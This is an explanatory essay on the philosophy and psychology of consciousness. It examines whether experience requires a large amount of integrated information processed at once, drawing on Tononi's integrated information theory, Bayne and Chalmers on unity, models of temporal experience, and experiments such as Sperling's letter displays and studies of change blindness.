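# Does consciousness require a large amount of integrated information to be processed at once?

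## What is the claim, and what argument leads to it?

The simultaneity requirement is the claim that whatever physical thing underlies an experience must hold or process a large amount of unified information at the same time. Its supporters usually start from how experience seems from the inside. Someone standing at a window takes in the street, the traffic noise and the cold of the glass all at once. Supporters infer that a brain, or anything else that has experiences, must also bring that much information together at once. If they are right, a system could behave intelligently and still have no experience because it never does this. The requirement has its sharpest consequences for digital computers.

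"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you have a toothache. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi describes consciousness as what we lose each night in dreamless sleep and regain when we wake.

The physical substrate of an experience consists of the physical parts and activity on which it depends. As evidence that consciousness has a physical substrate, Tononi points out that a blow to the head or a general anesthetic can take it away. Identifying which parts matter is much harder. The substrate of a toothache is presumably not the whole body, and it may not be the whole brain.

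Information here measures how many alternatives an outcome rules out. A toss of a fair coin yields 1 bit because it has two possible outcomes, and a roll of a fair die yields about 2.59 bits because it has six. Tononi uses this measure to compare a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor, when both face a screen that switches on and off. The photodiode has only two states, so it yields 1 bit when the screen lights up. The person could instead have seen any frame of any possible film, so "seeing light" rules out an enormous number of other states.

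Integration is the degree to which a whole does or specifies something that its separated parts do not. A digital camera has almost none. Tononi imagines a sensor chip made of a million photodiodes, each either on or off. The chip can be in any of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states, which amounts to a million bits of information. But no photodiode affects any other, so the camera would perform exactly as before if someone sawed the chip into a million pieces, whereas cutting up the parts of a brain that support consciousness would be catastrophic.

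In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016), the physicist Max Tegmark gives the idea a mathematical form that applies to any system. He starts with a table, M, of the probabilities with which each state of the system leads to each possible next state. He then divides the system into two parts, A and B, and looks for separate tables for the two parts that together reproduce M (in symbols, M = M<sub>A</sub> ⊗ M<sub>B</sub>). If such tables exist, the parts do not affect each other and there is no integration across that cut. If they don't, the size of the error in the best pair of tables measures the integration. The figure for the whole system is the lowest that any cut gives, because a system that can be divided without error is really two systems.

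### What the requirement demands

The claim sets three requirements, on the amount of information, its integration and its timing, and a system can meet some of them without the others. A camera chip, for example, holds a lot of information at once but doesn't integrate it.

There is no agreed figure for "a large amount". At a minimum, the argument needs more than one piece of information. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, think it is enough that a reader has at some time seen two words and experienced them together. Two words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 31 bits. That is much more than a light switch has, but far less than the repertoire of states Tononi has in mind.

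There is also disagreement about what integration requires. For Tegmark, it is enough that the system does not consist of nearly independent pieces. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, who works at the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), requires more. In *Fixed Buckets Can’t (Phenomenally) Bind*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, he compares a system of interacting parts to two meshed gears, where turning one turns the other but they are still two gears. On his view, even parts that interact very richly remain many tightly coupled things, and an experience requires a single thing.

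The timing requirement is the least clear, because "at once" can mean at least four things. Suppose a clerk has to find the total weight of ten parcels.

- **At one instant.** All ten parcels are on the scale at exactly noon. The equivalent for experience is co-instantiation: every physical ingredient of the experience is present at one and the same instant.
- **Within a short time window.** Each parcel crosses the scale at some point between noon and one minute past, but never two together.
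- **Stored together in one memory.** The clerk has written the ten weights on one sheet of paper. The scale may be empty by now.
- **Acting together in one causal event.** The pointer swings once, to a position that depends on all ten parcels.

The clerk can reach the same total by any of these methods, so we can't tell from the total alone which one the clerk used. Much of the dispute is about whether the difference matters for experience. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026) describes how a mind could fit one of the first two readings but not the other. The ingredients of what looks like a single experienced moment might occur in separate, much shorter stretches of physical time, with no instant that contains them all. Tononi's 2004 paper fits the window reading better. He estimates that a sensory experience takes up to 100–200 milliseconds to form fully, and that the longest single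 conscious moment lasts 2–3 seconds. Those are long times for a nerve cell and very long for a computer chip.

The fourth reading differs from the first because a pointer takes a moment to settle. Gómez-Emilsson's own proposal fits the fourth reading. He imagines physical units whose boundaries arise from their own dynamics. Much can happen inside such a unit, including partial computations that conflict, but only the single result affects the rest of the world, so from outside the whole process counts as one step. He notes that this is not quite "everything at once".

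The phrase "hold or process" also leaves open which of the two is required. The sheet of paper holds ten weights, and the moving pointer processes them. A closed novel holds a few million bits at once, and nobody thinks it has experiences. If holding were enough, the requirement would exclude very little, since any computer with an ordinary memory would meet the demands on amount and timing. So anyone who uses the requirement to argue that computers aren't conscious has to mean processing, or holding in some specially integrated way.

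The requirement states a necessary condition for consciousness, not a sufficient one. Fire needs oxygen, but oxygen can be present without a fire. Similarly, a system that fails the requirement would have no experience, while a system that meets it might or might not have any. Only a conscious system that lacked a large amount of integrated information would refute the requirement, so an unconscious machine that had it would be no objection.

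### The argument in four premises

Supporters rarely set the argument out in full, but most versions come to this:

1. A moment of experience contains much.
2. Its contents are unified: they belong to one experience.
3. The subject experiences them together, at the same time.
4. The physical substrate of an experience must share these features.

Therefore the physical substrate of an experience must hold or process much integrated information at once.

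Writers usually support premise 1 by listing the things present in a single experience. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) describe a subject who sees a red book and a green tree, hears birds, feels faintly hungry, has a sharp pain in the shoulder, is somewhat melancholy and is thinking about the nature of reality. Tononi reaches a similar conclusion, but he counts the alternatives that an experience rules out rather than the things present in it, as Bayne and Chalmers do. On his count, even staring at a blank, bright screen carries a vast amount of information. The two arguments are easy to confuse, and one that starts with the first kind of count and ends with the second needs an extra step to connect them.

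Tononi defends premise 2 on the grounds that people cannot see colors apart from shapes, or the left half of the visual field independently of the right, however hard they try. An example in *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience* (2024) shows why premises 2 and 3 are separate claims. A man at a concert sips beer while hearing the music, and he has a combined experience of music-with-beer. His friend in the next seat is drinking the same beer. The friend's taste of beer and the man's hearing of the music happen at the same time, but they are not parts of one experience, so experiences can be simultaneous without being unified. It is also not obvious that unified experiences must be simultaneous, since the notes of a tune seem to belong together although they arrive one after another.

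Premise 2 also has a very modest form. *Phenomenal Binding is incompatible with the Computational Theory of Mind* (2015), a post on the blog *Qualia Computing*, concedes that consciousness may not be as unified as common sense supposes. It argues that any unity, "however little that is", would still need an explanation that computation cannot give. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson weaken the premise in a similar way, which helps them answer philosophers who doubt that consciousness is unified overall. But if premise 2 assumes only a little unity, the argument can show only that the substrate needs a little integration, not the large amount stated in the requirement.

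The first three premises all rest on introspection, meaning a person's attention to their current experience and their judgment about it. QRI's *Binding Problem*, an article in the institute's wiki, acknowledges that someone who regards consciousness as an ordinary computational process may deny that an experience contains several bits of information at a time. *AI and Consciousness*, a book on whether machines could have experiences, has a chapter against using introspection to argue that certain features are essential to consciousness.

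Premise 4 is a different kind of premise, called a bridging principle, that links a feature of experience to a feature of its physical substrate. We can't learn it through introspection, because attending to a toothache doesn't reveal the neurons involved. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson take the term from the philosopher David Chalmers, and they allow that experiments may never be able to refute such a principle directly. People can still argue about how plausible it is, compare it with its rivals, and combine it with other assumptions to make testable predictions.

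The principle requires three features of experience (amount, unity and timing) to hold of the underlying matter too, and a person could accept this for one feature and reject it for another. Supporters are most careful about timing. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson distinguish functional binding, in which a system uses separate pieces of information together in behavior, from phenomenal binding, in which the pieces belong to one experience. They say a system can achieve functional binding by working through its steps in sequence, whereas phenomenal binding "requires at least phenomenal co-existence". This requirement concerns experience and does not specify what the underlying matter is doing at any instant. *How Quantum is Life?* sets out to explain how a person can experience many units of information at the same time, and it considers both a simultaneous and a non-simultaneous physical basis.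 The essay argues that classical physics fails in both cases, so it evidently does not treat introspection as enough to rule out the non-simultaneous one.

Outside academic journals, people often use bridging principles without naming them. *If digital computers are conscious*, another LessWrong post, starts from its author's conviction of experiencing a "phenomenal field" and asks where in the brain such a field might be. The author thinks it must be in a bounded and connected volume of space, which is partly why the author is interested in the brain's electromagnetic field. Like premise 4, this argument moves from how experience seems to how its substrate must be arranged, but it concerns space instead of time.

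### The weak version and the full one

Tegmark reports "broad agreement" on part of this requirement, that a conscious system must be able to store and process information in an integrated way. Following Tononi, he argues that if a system consisted of two nearly independent parts, they would feel like two separate conscious entities. He calls the claim that integration is necessary "rather uncontroversial", but he finds the further claim of Tononi's integrated information theory, that integration is also sufficient, "bold and controversial". He notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has criticized that further claim, and adds that a true measure of consciousness may involve requirements besides integration.

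This agreement does not support the full requirement. Tegmark's condition sets no minimum amount of information and does not require simultaneity. His measures concern how a system passes from one state to a later one, so they track influence over an interval. Parts need some time to affect each other, so a system can be thoroughly integrated in this sense even though no single instant contains the whole interaction. Even a proponent of global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes, can accept this condition without holding that consciousness requires a large amount of information at one instant.

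The full requirement appears most plainly in informal writing. In *Fixed Buckets*, Gómez-Emilsson uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off by a simple rule. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbors, so one update uses nine bits and the rule. Even on this generous count, he writes, the unit is small and local and comes "nowhere near the information content of an experience". He doesn't count patterns that spread across many cells, because he thinks they are descriptions that an observer imposes. In an earlier post, *The reality of wholes*, he suggests that a single physical unit might instead have many features that can vary, all present simultaneously and so integrated that they behave as one thing. This account requires a large amount of information, strong integration and simultaneity, and it takes "at once"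 to mean joint action in a single event.

*Abandoning functionalism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, moves toward the same conclusion using the example of seeing a basketball. Different regions of the brain handle different properties of the ball, yet the viewer sees one ball, perhaps while also seeing a player, hearing a bell and tasting popcorn. The author, who signs as Alfredo, grants that people disagree about how many things a person can attend to at a time. But he thinks our awareness of several things at once is as uncontroversial as the fact that a reader can see a green square and a blue circle together. He concludes that any theory of consciousness must explain how these contents are bound together, and he doubts that functionalism, the view that mental states are a matter of what a system does, could ever do so. He finds the electromagnetic fields that neurons produce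 more promising.

One reader replied that if such fields do bind information together, a functionalist could add them to the theory as one more channel of communication. This reply challenges only premise 4, the step from the example of the green square and the blue circle to the physics.

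## Does introspection show that experiences at a moment are unified and simultaneous?

Almost everyone would agree that they can see a green square and a blue circle together, but it is harder to say what "together" means. Two premises of the argument depend on its meaning. One is that the contents of an experience are unified, and the other is that the subject has them at the same time. Introspection reasonably supports the claim about unity, at least for ordinary waking adults. It supports the claim about time much less, because philosophers who attend closely to their own experience still disagree about whether a single moment of it lasts an instant or a second or more.

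### Having two experiences and having them together

Bayne and Chalmers consider someone who is in pain while looking at a book. Each experience feels like something on its own. They think that having both at once also feels like something, and that this joint experience includes the other two. They say that the joint experience "subsumes" the other two, and they call two experiences phenomenally unified when a single experience subsumes both.

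The claim that a subject's experiences at a moment are all unified goes beyond saying that the subject has each of them, because a conjunction of experiences need not itself be an experience. The philosopher Susan Hurley discussed the possibility of a subject in whom two experiences are each unified with a third but not with each other. That subject would have all three experiences, but there would be nothing it is like to have all three together. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that such a case is impossible and perhaps incoherent, but ruling it out is still a substantive claim.

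Bayne and Chalmers's unity thesis is that, necessarily, any set of phenomenal states that a subject has at a time is phenomenally unified. This is a strong claim, because one possible subject with two unconnected experiences at the same time would refute it. They say they are not certain that it is true, and argue only that it is plausible and that nobody has a conclusive argument against it.

They also exclude some kinds of unity from their thesis. One is the unity of experiences directed at the same object, as when someone sees the color and the shape of one book. Hearing a birdsong and feeling a pain in the shoulder are not unified in that way. The thesis also doesn't require conscious states to involve a single area or mechanism in the brain, so a person could accept all of it and still think that the physical substrate of an experience is scattered. Tim Bayne makes this point again in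 *Phenomenal Unity*, a chapter of a later book. He says that the experience of seeing a book is part of a larger experience, but that the physical substrates of the two need not be related as part to whole.

Phenomenal unity also differs from access unity. Two states are access-unified if the subject can jointly report their contents, reason about them and use them to control behavior. Bayne and Chalmers argue that access unity sometimes fails. Their main example is an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling showed people twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a quarter of a second. A tone then indicated which row to report. On average people got 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row it was, but when they had to report the whole grid they got only about 4.5 of the twelve. The natural reading is that each row was available for report but the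 three rows together were not, because people could access only a limited amount of information at one time. Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to think that phenomenal unity failed as well, because there was still something it was like to see the whole grid, whether the letters looked sharp or like hazy patches.

Supporters of the simultaneity requirement need to show that experiences have phenomenal unity, because a system that works step by step could have both access unity and functional binding. But if people can't report a whole experience at once, they can't demonstrate phenomenal unity that way, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

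### What the evidence of introspection is worth

In *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, another chapter of the same book, Bayne writes that the plausibility of the unity thesis "derives largely from introspection". Someone who considers their overall experience will probably judge that everything in it belongs to one state. Bayne calls this the unity judgement and concedes that it does not entail the unity thesis. To infer the thesis from the judgement, we have to generalize from our own case to other people's, and from the moments when we introspect to the moments when we don't.

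He thinks it is fairly safe to generalize from one person's consciousness to other people's. We can't infer much about other people's tastes from one person's love of Vegemite, but a substance that poisons one person will probably poison others. He expects the structure of consciousness to generalize more like the effects of poison, because it probably depends on deep and stable features that human minds share.

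Bayne worries more about inferring that experiences are also unified when people aren't introspecting. Opening a refrigerator door turns on the light, so the light is on whenever someone checks. Introspection might likewise produce the unity that people find when they introspect. Bayne thinks it more likely that introspection developed late, in minds whose experiences were already unified. But he allows that unity may depend on abilities that usually accompany introspection, such as working memory, and he has only a hunch that it doesn't. If it does, unity would be most likely to fail in states like delirium and dreaming, when people are least able to check.

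He concludes that we should treat the unity thesis as "innocent until proven guilty", without putting too much faith in it yet. He thinks the case for it gets weaker the further someone is from normal waking consciousness. The presumption is sensible for people who are awake and well, but the simultaneity requirement is meant to cover every possible conscious system.

### Is togetherness one more thing in the experience?

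Hurley objects that a feeling of togetherness can't be what unifies the sight of the book with the pain, because that feeling would be "just more content". The subject would then have three things in experience instead of two, and we would still need to explain what unifies the three. Adding another feeling of togetherness would raise the same question about four.

The philosopher Michael Tye uses a version of this objection against any view, including Bayne's, that treats unity as a relation between experiences. According to Bayne's *Phenomenal Unity*, Tye argues that if unity makes a difference to what an experience is like, the subject must experience the unifying relation. That relation would then have a feel of its own, and another relation would have to unify that feel with the rest of the experience. The subject would have to experience this second relation too, and so on without end.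 Tye concludes that unity must hold between the things we experience, such as the loudness of a sound and the sweetness of a taste, and not between experiences.

Bayne replies that if the argument worked, it would work against Tye too. Experiencing the loudness and the sweetness together must differ somehow from experiencing them separately, and asking whether the subject experiences that difference would start the same regress. Bayne also sees no reason why a feeling of unity, unlike other experiences, should be able to bind itself along with everything else.

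He himself rejects the step that the regress depends on. He argues that a relation can affect what an experience is like without the subject experiencing the relation. On this view, unity is a way of experiencing things rather than an additional thing experienced. Similarly, playing a tune faster changes how it sounds without adding a note.

This reply stops the regress, but if unity is not an item in experience, nobody can find it by introspection. Bayne accepts that we can't attend to the relation itself. He thinks we infer it from the fact that we experience an apple, a trumpet and an itch together, because these contents could not be together unless the experiences that carry them were unified.

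Hurley's work also suggests a way for that inference to go wrong. Suppose one subject has a single stream of consciousness containing two contents, P and Q, and another has two separate streams that each contain both. Both subjects will judge that their consciousness is unified, but the second will be mistaken and could notice nothing that would reveal the mistake. In *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, Bayne replies that the second subject is impossible. He counts experiences by whose they are, when they occur and what they are like, so two experiences that match in all three respects are one. He adds that even if duplicates were possible, we have no good reason to think that ordinary people have them, although some researchers have inferred from split-brain patients that they do.

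That answer may protect the unity thesis, but it is less useful for drawing conclusions about the physical substrate, which Bayne deliberately leaves out of his way of counting. The experience of P and Q could be carried by one physical state or two separate ones, and we can't tell which by introspection.

### The exchange in *Entropy*

In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose a way to model how the parts of an experience make up the whole. In the draft they submitted to the journal *Entropy*, they wrote that joint experience always has "an additional phenomenal quality of unity" that makes it irreducible to its parts. One anonymous reviewer, whose report the journal published, thought this claim was unnecessarily strong. The reviewer pointed to theories on which separate "hotspots" in the brain each produce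 their own part of consciousness, with no process that integrates them. The reviewer also warned that people usually argue for unity from vision, which may be unlike the rest of experience.

The published sentence omits the word "additional". It still describes joint experience as always having the quality of unity, but now the whole only "seems" irreducible to a simple aggregate of its parts. Elsewhere, the paper rejects the idea that unity is an additional property, because it leads to the infinite regress, and treats unity as a structural relation between the parts. This is close to Bayne's position. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) instead counts unity among the aspects of an experience. For a set X of aspects that occur together, there is a further "phenomenal unity aspect", written a<sub>X</sub>. This appears to bring back the regress, since the larger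 set made up of X and a<sub>X</sub> would seem to need its own unity aspect.

To test for unity, Lee-Youngzie and colleagues use sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with whether local pieces of information fit together into a whole. In their example, people look at two striped patches, one on each side of a fixation point. They judge how similar the whole display is to other displays, then make the same judgments while attending only to the left side, the right side or the line between them. If the judgments for the two sides agree where the sides meet, they can be "glued" into a description of the whole. A number called the consistency radius measures how much they disagree. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues present the method as a preliminary sketch that still needs experiments, and it covers only vision within a single moment.

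Even a successful experiment might provide more evidence about coherence than about subsumption. Bayne and Chalmers set coherence aside because one experience can subsume two others whose contents conflict. The difference matters because Dietz and Robinson (2026), who also co-wrote the *Entropy* paper, suggest in *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures* that we do not experience "everything all at once" and that our experience is coherent to varying degrees. Their running example is binocular rivalry, in which the two eyes receive images that don't match and the one a person sees can change abruptly. The images don't combine into one scene, but the person may still have a single unified experience before the change and another after it.

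### How long is a moment?

The unity thesis is about the experiences a subject has "at a time", but it does not specify how long that time is. Bayne allows for either an instant or a brief period, though he suspects that no experience is instantaneous.

Suppose someone sings do, re, mi, and each note lasts 0.3 seconds. A listener hears a rising tune, even though do is over by the time mi sounds. If we are directly aware only of the present, and the present has no duration, it is hard to see how anyone could hear the tune. But we seem to experience a short stretch of time as now, although part of it is already past. In 1890 the psychologist William James popularized E. R. Clay's term for this stretch, the "specious present". Clay thought that all the notes in a bar of a song can seem present to the listener.

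The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) compares in detail philosophers' three main models of how we experience, or seem to experience, such a stretch.

On the **cinematic model**, experience is a rapid series of static snapshots, each lasting an instant or not much longer. While mi sounds, the listener hears only mi. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch commit integrated information theory to a version of this model with snapshots of about a hundred milliseconds, so the tune would take about nine of them. The usual objection is that having experiences one after another is not enough to experience one thing following another. The philosopher Barry Dainton imagines five people in a line, facing a tennis match with their eyes closed, who each open their eyes for a moment in turn. Together they have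 five successive experiences of the match, but none of them sees anything move. Defenders of the model, such as Philippe Chuard, agree that we seem to hear one note follow another. They explain this by the order of the snapshots, our memories of earlier ones and our failure to notice small gaps.

On the **retentional model**, a momentary or very brief state presents the whole tune. Edmund Husserl, who developed the best-known version, held that we have a live impression of the current note, "retentions" of the notes just past and some anticipation of what comes next. While mi sounds, the listener is aware of mi as present, re as just past and do as a little further past. The listener experiences a tune lasting 0.9 seconds, but the state that presents it may last almost no time. Many recent defenders compare this to other kinds of representation, such as a sentence about a week-long strike,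 which does not take a week to read.

This model fits the simultaneity requirement best, since it puts information about all three notes into one state at one time. Its supporters have often relied on the principle that a person aware of a succession must be aware of it at a single moment, which is premise 3 applied to a hard case. But the comparison with sentences also creates a problem for the requirement. If a state can represent 0.9 seconds without lasting 0.9 seconds, we can't infer the timing of a state from the timing of what it represents. A drawn-out process might therefore be able to represent several things as simultaneous.

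On the **extensional model**, the experience of hearing the tune lasts as long as the tune, 0.9 seconds, so no instant contains all of it. The psychologist William Stern defended this view in 1897. He rejected as dogma the claim that we can apprehend things together only if they are in consciousness simultaneously, and answered, "As a whole, yes; as simultaneous, no". If he was right, an experience can be unified even though its parts are not simultaneous, so premise 2 does not support premise 3.

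The extensional model has to explain how these stretches join up. Suppose the specious present holds only two notes. The listener first experiences do-re and then re-mi, so it seems that re should be heard twice. Bertrand Russell and, later, John Foster answered that the two experiences overlap and share a single hearing of re. Do is then experienced together with re, and re with mi, but do is not experienced together with mi. Bayne and Chalmers found this pattern hard to make sense of in Hurley's partly unified subject, but it is unavoidable for experiences spread over time. Without it, as Russell saw, the chain of overlaps would put everything we have heard since waking into one moment.

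Writers also disagree about how long the moment lasts in clock time. Rick Grush suggests that within intervals shorter than about 200 milliseconds, we no longer experience events as past, present and future, only as earlier and later than one another. Carlos Montemayor estimates that what he calls the phenomenal present lasts between half a second and three seconds, up to thirty times as long as Tononi and Koch's snapshots. These writers may disagree partly because they are not all describing the same thing.

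Introspection has not settled which model is right. Ian Phillips thinks it favors an extended experience, because our experience of a tune seems to unfold along with the notes and could not systematically mislead us about its own timing. Chuard thinks a series of snapshots would seem just the same to us. Dainton believes he finds earlier and later notes directly joined in his experience, while Simon Prosser writes that he is not at all certain what that would be like, unless it is simply short-term memory. Geoff Lee thinks very brief states present these longer stretches of time, but he prefers to argue from how the brain processes information about time rather than from introspection.

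Supporters of the requirement could appeal to a chord instead of a melody, such as two voices singing do and mi at once. The listener hears the notes as simultaneous, and all three models can allow for that. But that leaves open how long the hearing takes. Phillips holds that stretches of experience are more fundamental than instants, so what a person hears at an instant depends on the longer stretch that contains it. On his view, the two notes would be together in experience because they belong to the same stretch. The listener could be right to hear them as simultaneous even if the brain activity behind the experience never all occurred at one instant.

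## How much information does one moment of experience contain?

Hearing two notes together is a very small experience, but the simultaneity requirement calls for a large amount of information. Its supporters think ordinary experience contains that much, because a glance at a street seems to take in hundreds of things. Experiments on vision only partly support this impression. People who glance at a display can report about four items, although for a fraction of a second they have at least twice as many available. They also miss large changes in what they are looking at. Researchers disagree about whether people experience the detail they can't report. They also use "information" in two senses, and the experience of a blank screen contains very little in one sense and an enormous amount in the other.

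### Twelve letters in a flash

People who see a dozen letters for an instant usually insist that they saw more than they can name. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, tested whether they were right. He couldn't just ask them to list every letter, because people forget some of the letters before they can report them. Instead, he used the principle behind school exams, which is that a teacher can estimate how much a student knows from a few questions, as long as the student doesn't know the questions in advance.

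Sperling tested five people over a series of sessions. He usually lit each card for 50 milliseconds, though Bayne and Chalmers's account of the experiment says 250. When asked to write down all twelve symbols on a card, people put an average of 4.3 in the right places. Looking for longer hardly helped. On cards with fewer symbols, people did about as well after 15 milliseconds as after 500.

When a tone just after the flash told people which row to write down, they got about three quarters of it right. They could not have known in advance which row to remember, so Sperling inferred that they had about three quarters of the whole card available, or 9.1 of the twelve symbols. Individual averages ran from 8.1 to 11.0. When the tone came a second later, people got only 38% of the row right, equivalent to between four and five symbols on the whole card.

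We can express these results in bits. A letter drawn at random from an alphabet of 26 carries log<sub>2</sub> 26, or about 4.7 bits. Twelve such letters carry about 56 bits, and the four or so that people can report carry about 19. Sperling's twelve-symbol cards mixed consonants and digits according to a fixed rule, so they carried slightly less, 53.6 bits. He calculated that people had 40.6 of those bits available just after the flash. A review from 1956 had put the human maximum at under 25 bits per glance. Sperling considered 40.6 bits a lower bound, since more complex cards might have produced a higher figure.

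These figures cover only the identities of the symbols, not the thickness of the strokes, the color of the card or the dim room around it, which may all be part of the experience. They also measure what people had available to report, and people may not have experienced all of it. Sperling thought people were reading from a fading visual image, partly because most viewers said the letters still looked readable when a tone sounded 150 milliseconds after the flash. But he defined this image by people's behavior, namely that they act as though the card were still lit.

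### Does experience contain more than people can report?

In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), the philosopher Ned Block argues that people experience nearly all the letters. He assumes they can report about 3.5 letters from whichever row the tone picks out, slightly more than Sperling found. The brain must therefore hold enough detail to identify about 10.5 of the twelve letters. People also say they saw all or almost all of them, so Block concludes that this detail was conscious. Yet only three or four letters can reach thought and report, which he calls cognitive access. He therefore holds that experience has a higher capacity than cognitive access and "overflows" it.

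Block accepts that the person could have reported any one of the letters, even though most of them must go unreported. In the same way, most people who enter a lottery must lose, but any of them could have won.

Critics accept that the brain holds the detail but deny that the detail is conscious before the tone. On one version of their view, people at first experience only something letter-like in each position, without any particular shape. The tone then draws attention to one row, and unconsciously stored information turns that row into specific letters. Block finds it hard to understand what experiencing a letter with no particular shape would be like. He also sees no independent evidence that unconscious visual memory is so detailed.

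In another version, people experience scattered fragments of letters and mistake them for whole ones. As evidence, Sid Kouider and colleagues included rotated and mirror-image letters in a display like Sperling's. People sometimes reported an ordinary R when a reversed R had appeared in a row the tone did not pick out. Block replies that the experimenters had made the display faint and followed it with a masking pattern, so people could report only about 1.5 letters per row. Even then, he says, the illusion produced errors only 10–15% of the time.

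Block also draws on experiments by a group in Amsterdam, in which the extra memory lasts for several seconds. People see eight rectangles for a quarter of a second. The rectangles vanish and later reappear, and one may have turned. If a line marks the rectangle to check only when the display returns, people remember about four. If the line appears during the gap, one second after the rectangles vanish, they remember about seven, and after four seconds they still remember five. A magnetic pulse to a frontal part of the brain that supports working memory reduced the four-item memory but not the larger one, which suggests that the two memories are at least partly separate. Block concedes that the longer delay helps his critics in one way, because it gives attention time to move between rectangles and make each one specific in turn.

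The philosopher Ian Phillips responds that people could be making correct guesses from information they aren't conscious of. This happens in blindsight, where people with damage to visual parts of the brain deny seeing an object but can still answer questions about it. Block thinks unconscious memory is too weak to explain the results. He cites an experiment in which people who said they hadn't seen a tilted pattern at all compared it correctly with a later one only slightly more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the experimenters had masked that pattern to make it hard to see, and the Amsterdam rectangles, which were in plain view, might leave a much stronger unconscious trace.

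Both sides also tend to count items, which can mislead. Block cites an experiment in which people held an image of twelve dots in mind for several seconds, remembering about 90% of them. Twelve dots are three times as many items as four letters, but they carry only slightly more information. There are about 5.2 million ways to place twelve dots on a grid of 25 positions, so the pattern carries about 22 bits, compared with about 19 bits for four letters.

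The dispute may also rest on a mistaken view of memory. *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?* argues that these experiments don't support Block, and rejects the common view that visual memory is a series of stores, each holding less than the one before. Block calls the issue open and accepts overflow only tentatively. For Sperling's display, the two views differ by about 30 bits. People experience 49 bits if they experience 10.5 specific letters, or 19 bits if they experience four, plus whatever a vague impression of the others adds.

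### What people fail to notice

Researchers who think experience is sparse point to how much people miss. In a typical demonstration of change blindness, two versions of a photograph alternate with a blank screen between them. In one of Block's examples, the line where the background changes is level with a person's nose in one version and with the chin in the other. People can stare at such a pair for up to a minute without finding the difference, and they can hardly believe they missed it once someone points it out.

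Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something unexpected while attending to something else. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked 192 people to count the passes between basketball players in a video. Nearly half did not notice when a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game.

People may miss things like these because they never experience them, or because they experience them but fail to compare or remember them. To notice a change, a person has to remember the first picture and compare it with the second. Block thinks people usually see the part that changes but don't classify it in a way that would let them make the comparison. Someone could likewise see a gorilla and forget it, although it is hard to believe that nearly half of an audience would.

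Forgetting is a less plausible explanation in a study of color, because the change was so large and lasted so long. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) showed people 360-degree videos of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal and a street dance, in virtual reality headsets that tracked their eyes. Partway through the fifth scene, the headset took five seconds to remove the color from everything outside a circle that followed their gaze. Color inside the circle also faded toward the edge. The surroundings stayed gray for eight seconds. The experimenters then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether anything had been different about the colors.

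The first experiment had 160 participants, 40 for each size of circle. With the smallest circle, which had a radius of 10 degrees and took up less than 5% of the visual field, 30% of people noticed nothing. The proportion rose to 50% with a radius of 17.5 degrees, 65% with 25 degrees and 83% with 32.5 degrees. Everyone could see the effect when the experimenters showed it to them afterward, so their eyes could detect it. In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the loss of color and pressed a button when they saw it. Even then, they typically missed it if it began more than about 37.5 degrees from where they were looking.

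These results weaken arguments based on a person's confident impression that their whole visual field is full of color. But 70% of people noticed when the circle was smallest, so most were taking in at least some color from farther out. The study also doesn't show what the others experienced. They may have experienced gray without noticing it, had an experience that didn't specify any color there, or kept experiencing color that was no longer on the screen. Cohen and colleagues think a failure of awareness is a more likely explanation than a failure of memory, but they doubt that an experiment like theirs could settle the question, because such experiments depend on what people can report afterward.

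If people went on experiencing the missing color, their experience contained more than the screen was showing them. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) looked to memory to explain why experience seems so fully colored. In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, they report that predictions from memory of a scene enhance awareness of color in peripheral vision as people look around. If memory adds color to experience, measuring what people take in from a scene will miss some of what they experience. Dreams are an extreme case, since they can be vivid while almost nothing comes in through the senses.

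People sometimes know that they see less well at the edges of their vision. In *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge how varied the colors were in different parts of a display. Participants did worse in peripheral areas that they gave little attention, but their confidence ratings showed that they were well aware of this.

### Seeing the scene as a summary

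Michael Cohen, who led the color study, had earlier written *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* (2016) with the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher. They suggest, as a compromise, that people see a few things in detail and the rest of the scene as summary statistics, such as the average size or color of a group of objects. Someone looking at a blueberry bush might see two or three berries clearly and the rest as many small, mostly dark blue things. This could explain why the bush seems to fill the visual field although the person can say little about any particular berry.

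People seem to be good at summarizing the features of a group. According to *Explicit access to detailed representations of feature distributions*, they can report many of a group's averages, and how much its members vary, with surprising accuracy, but they do poorly when asked about single members.

A summary takes much less information than a full list. If each of twenty berries can have any of 16 sizes, listing all their sizes takes 80 bits, whereas giving an average and a spread on the same scale takes 8. But it is hard to see how a summary could account for the whole experience. *An embarrassment of richnesses* gives the example of someone who sees a group of circles of different sizes toward the edge of their vision. If only an average underlies the experience, every circle should look the same size. With the spread as well, the person could tell that the sizes differ, but not which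 circle is the big one.

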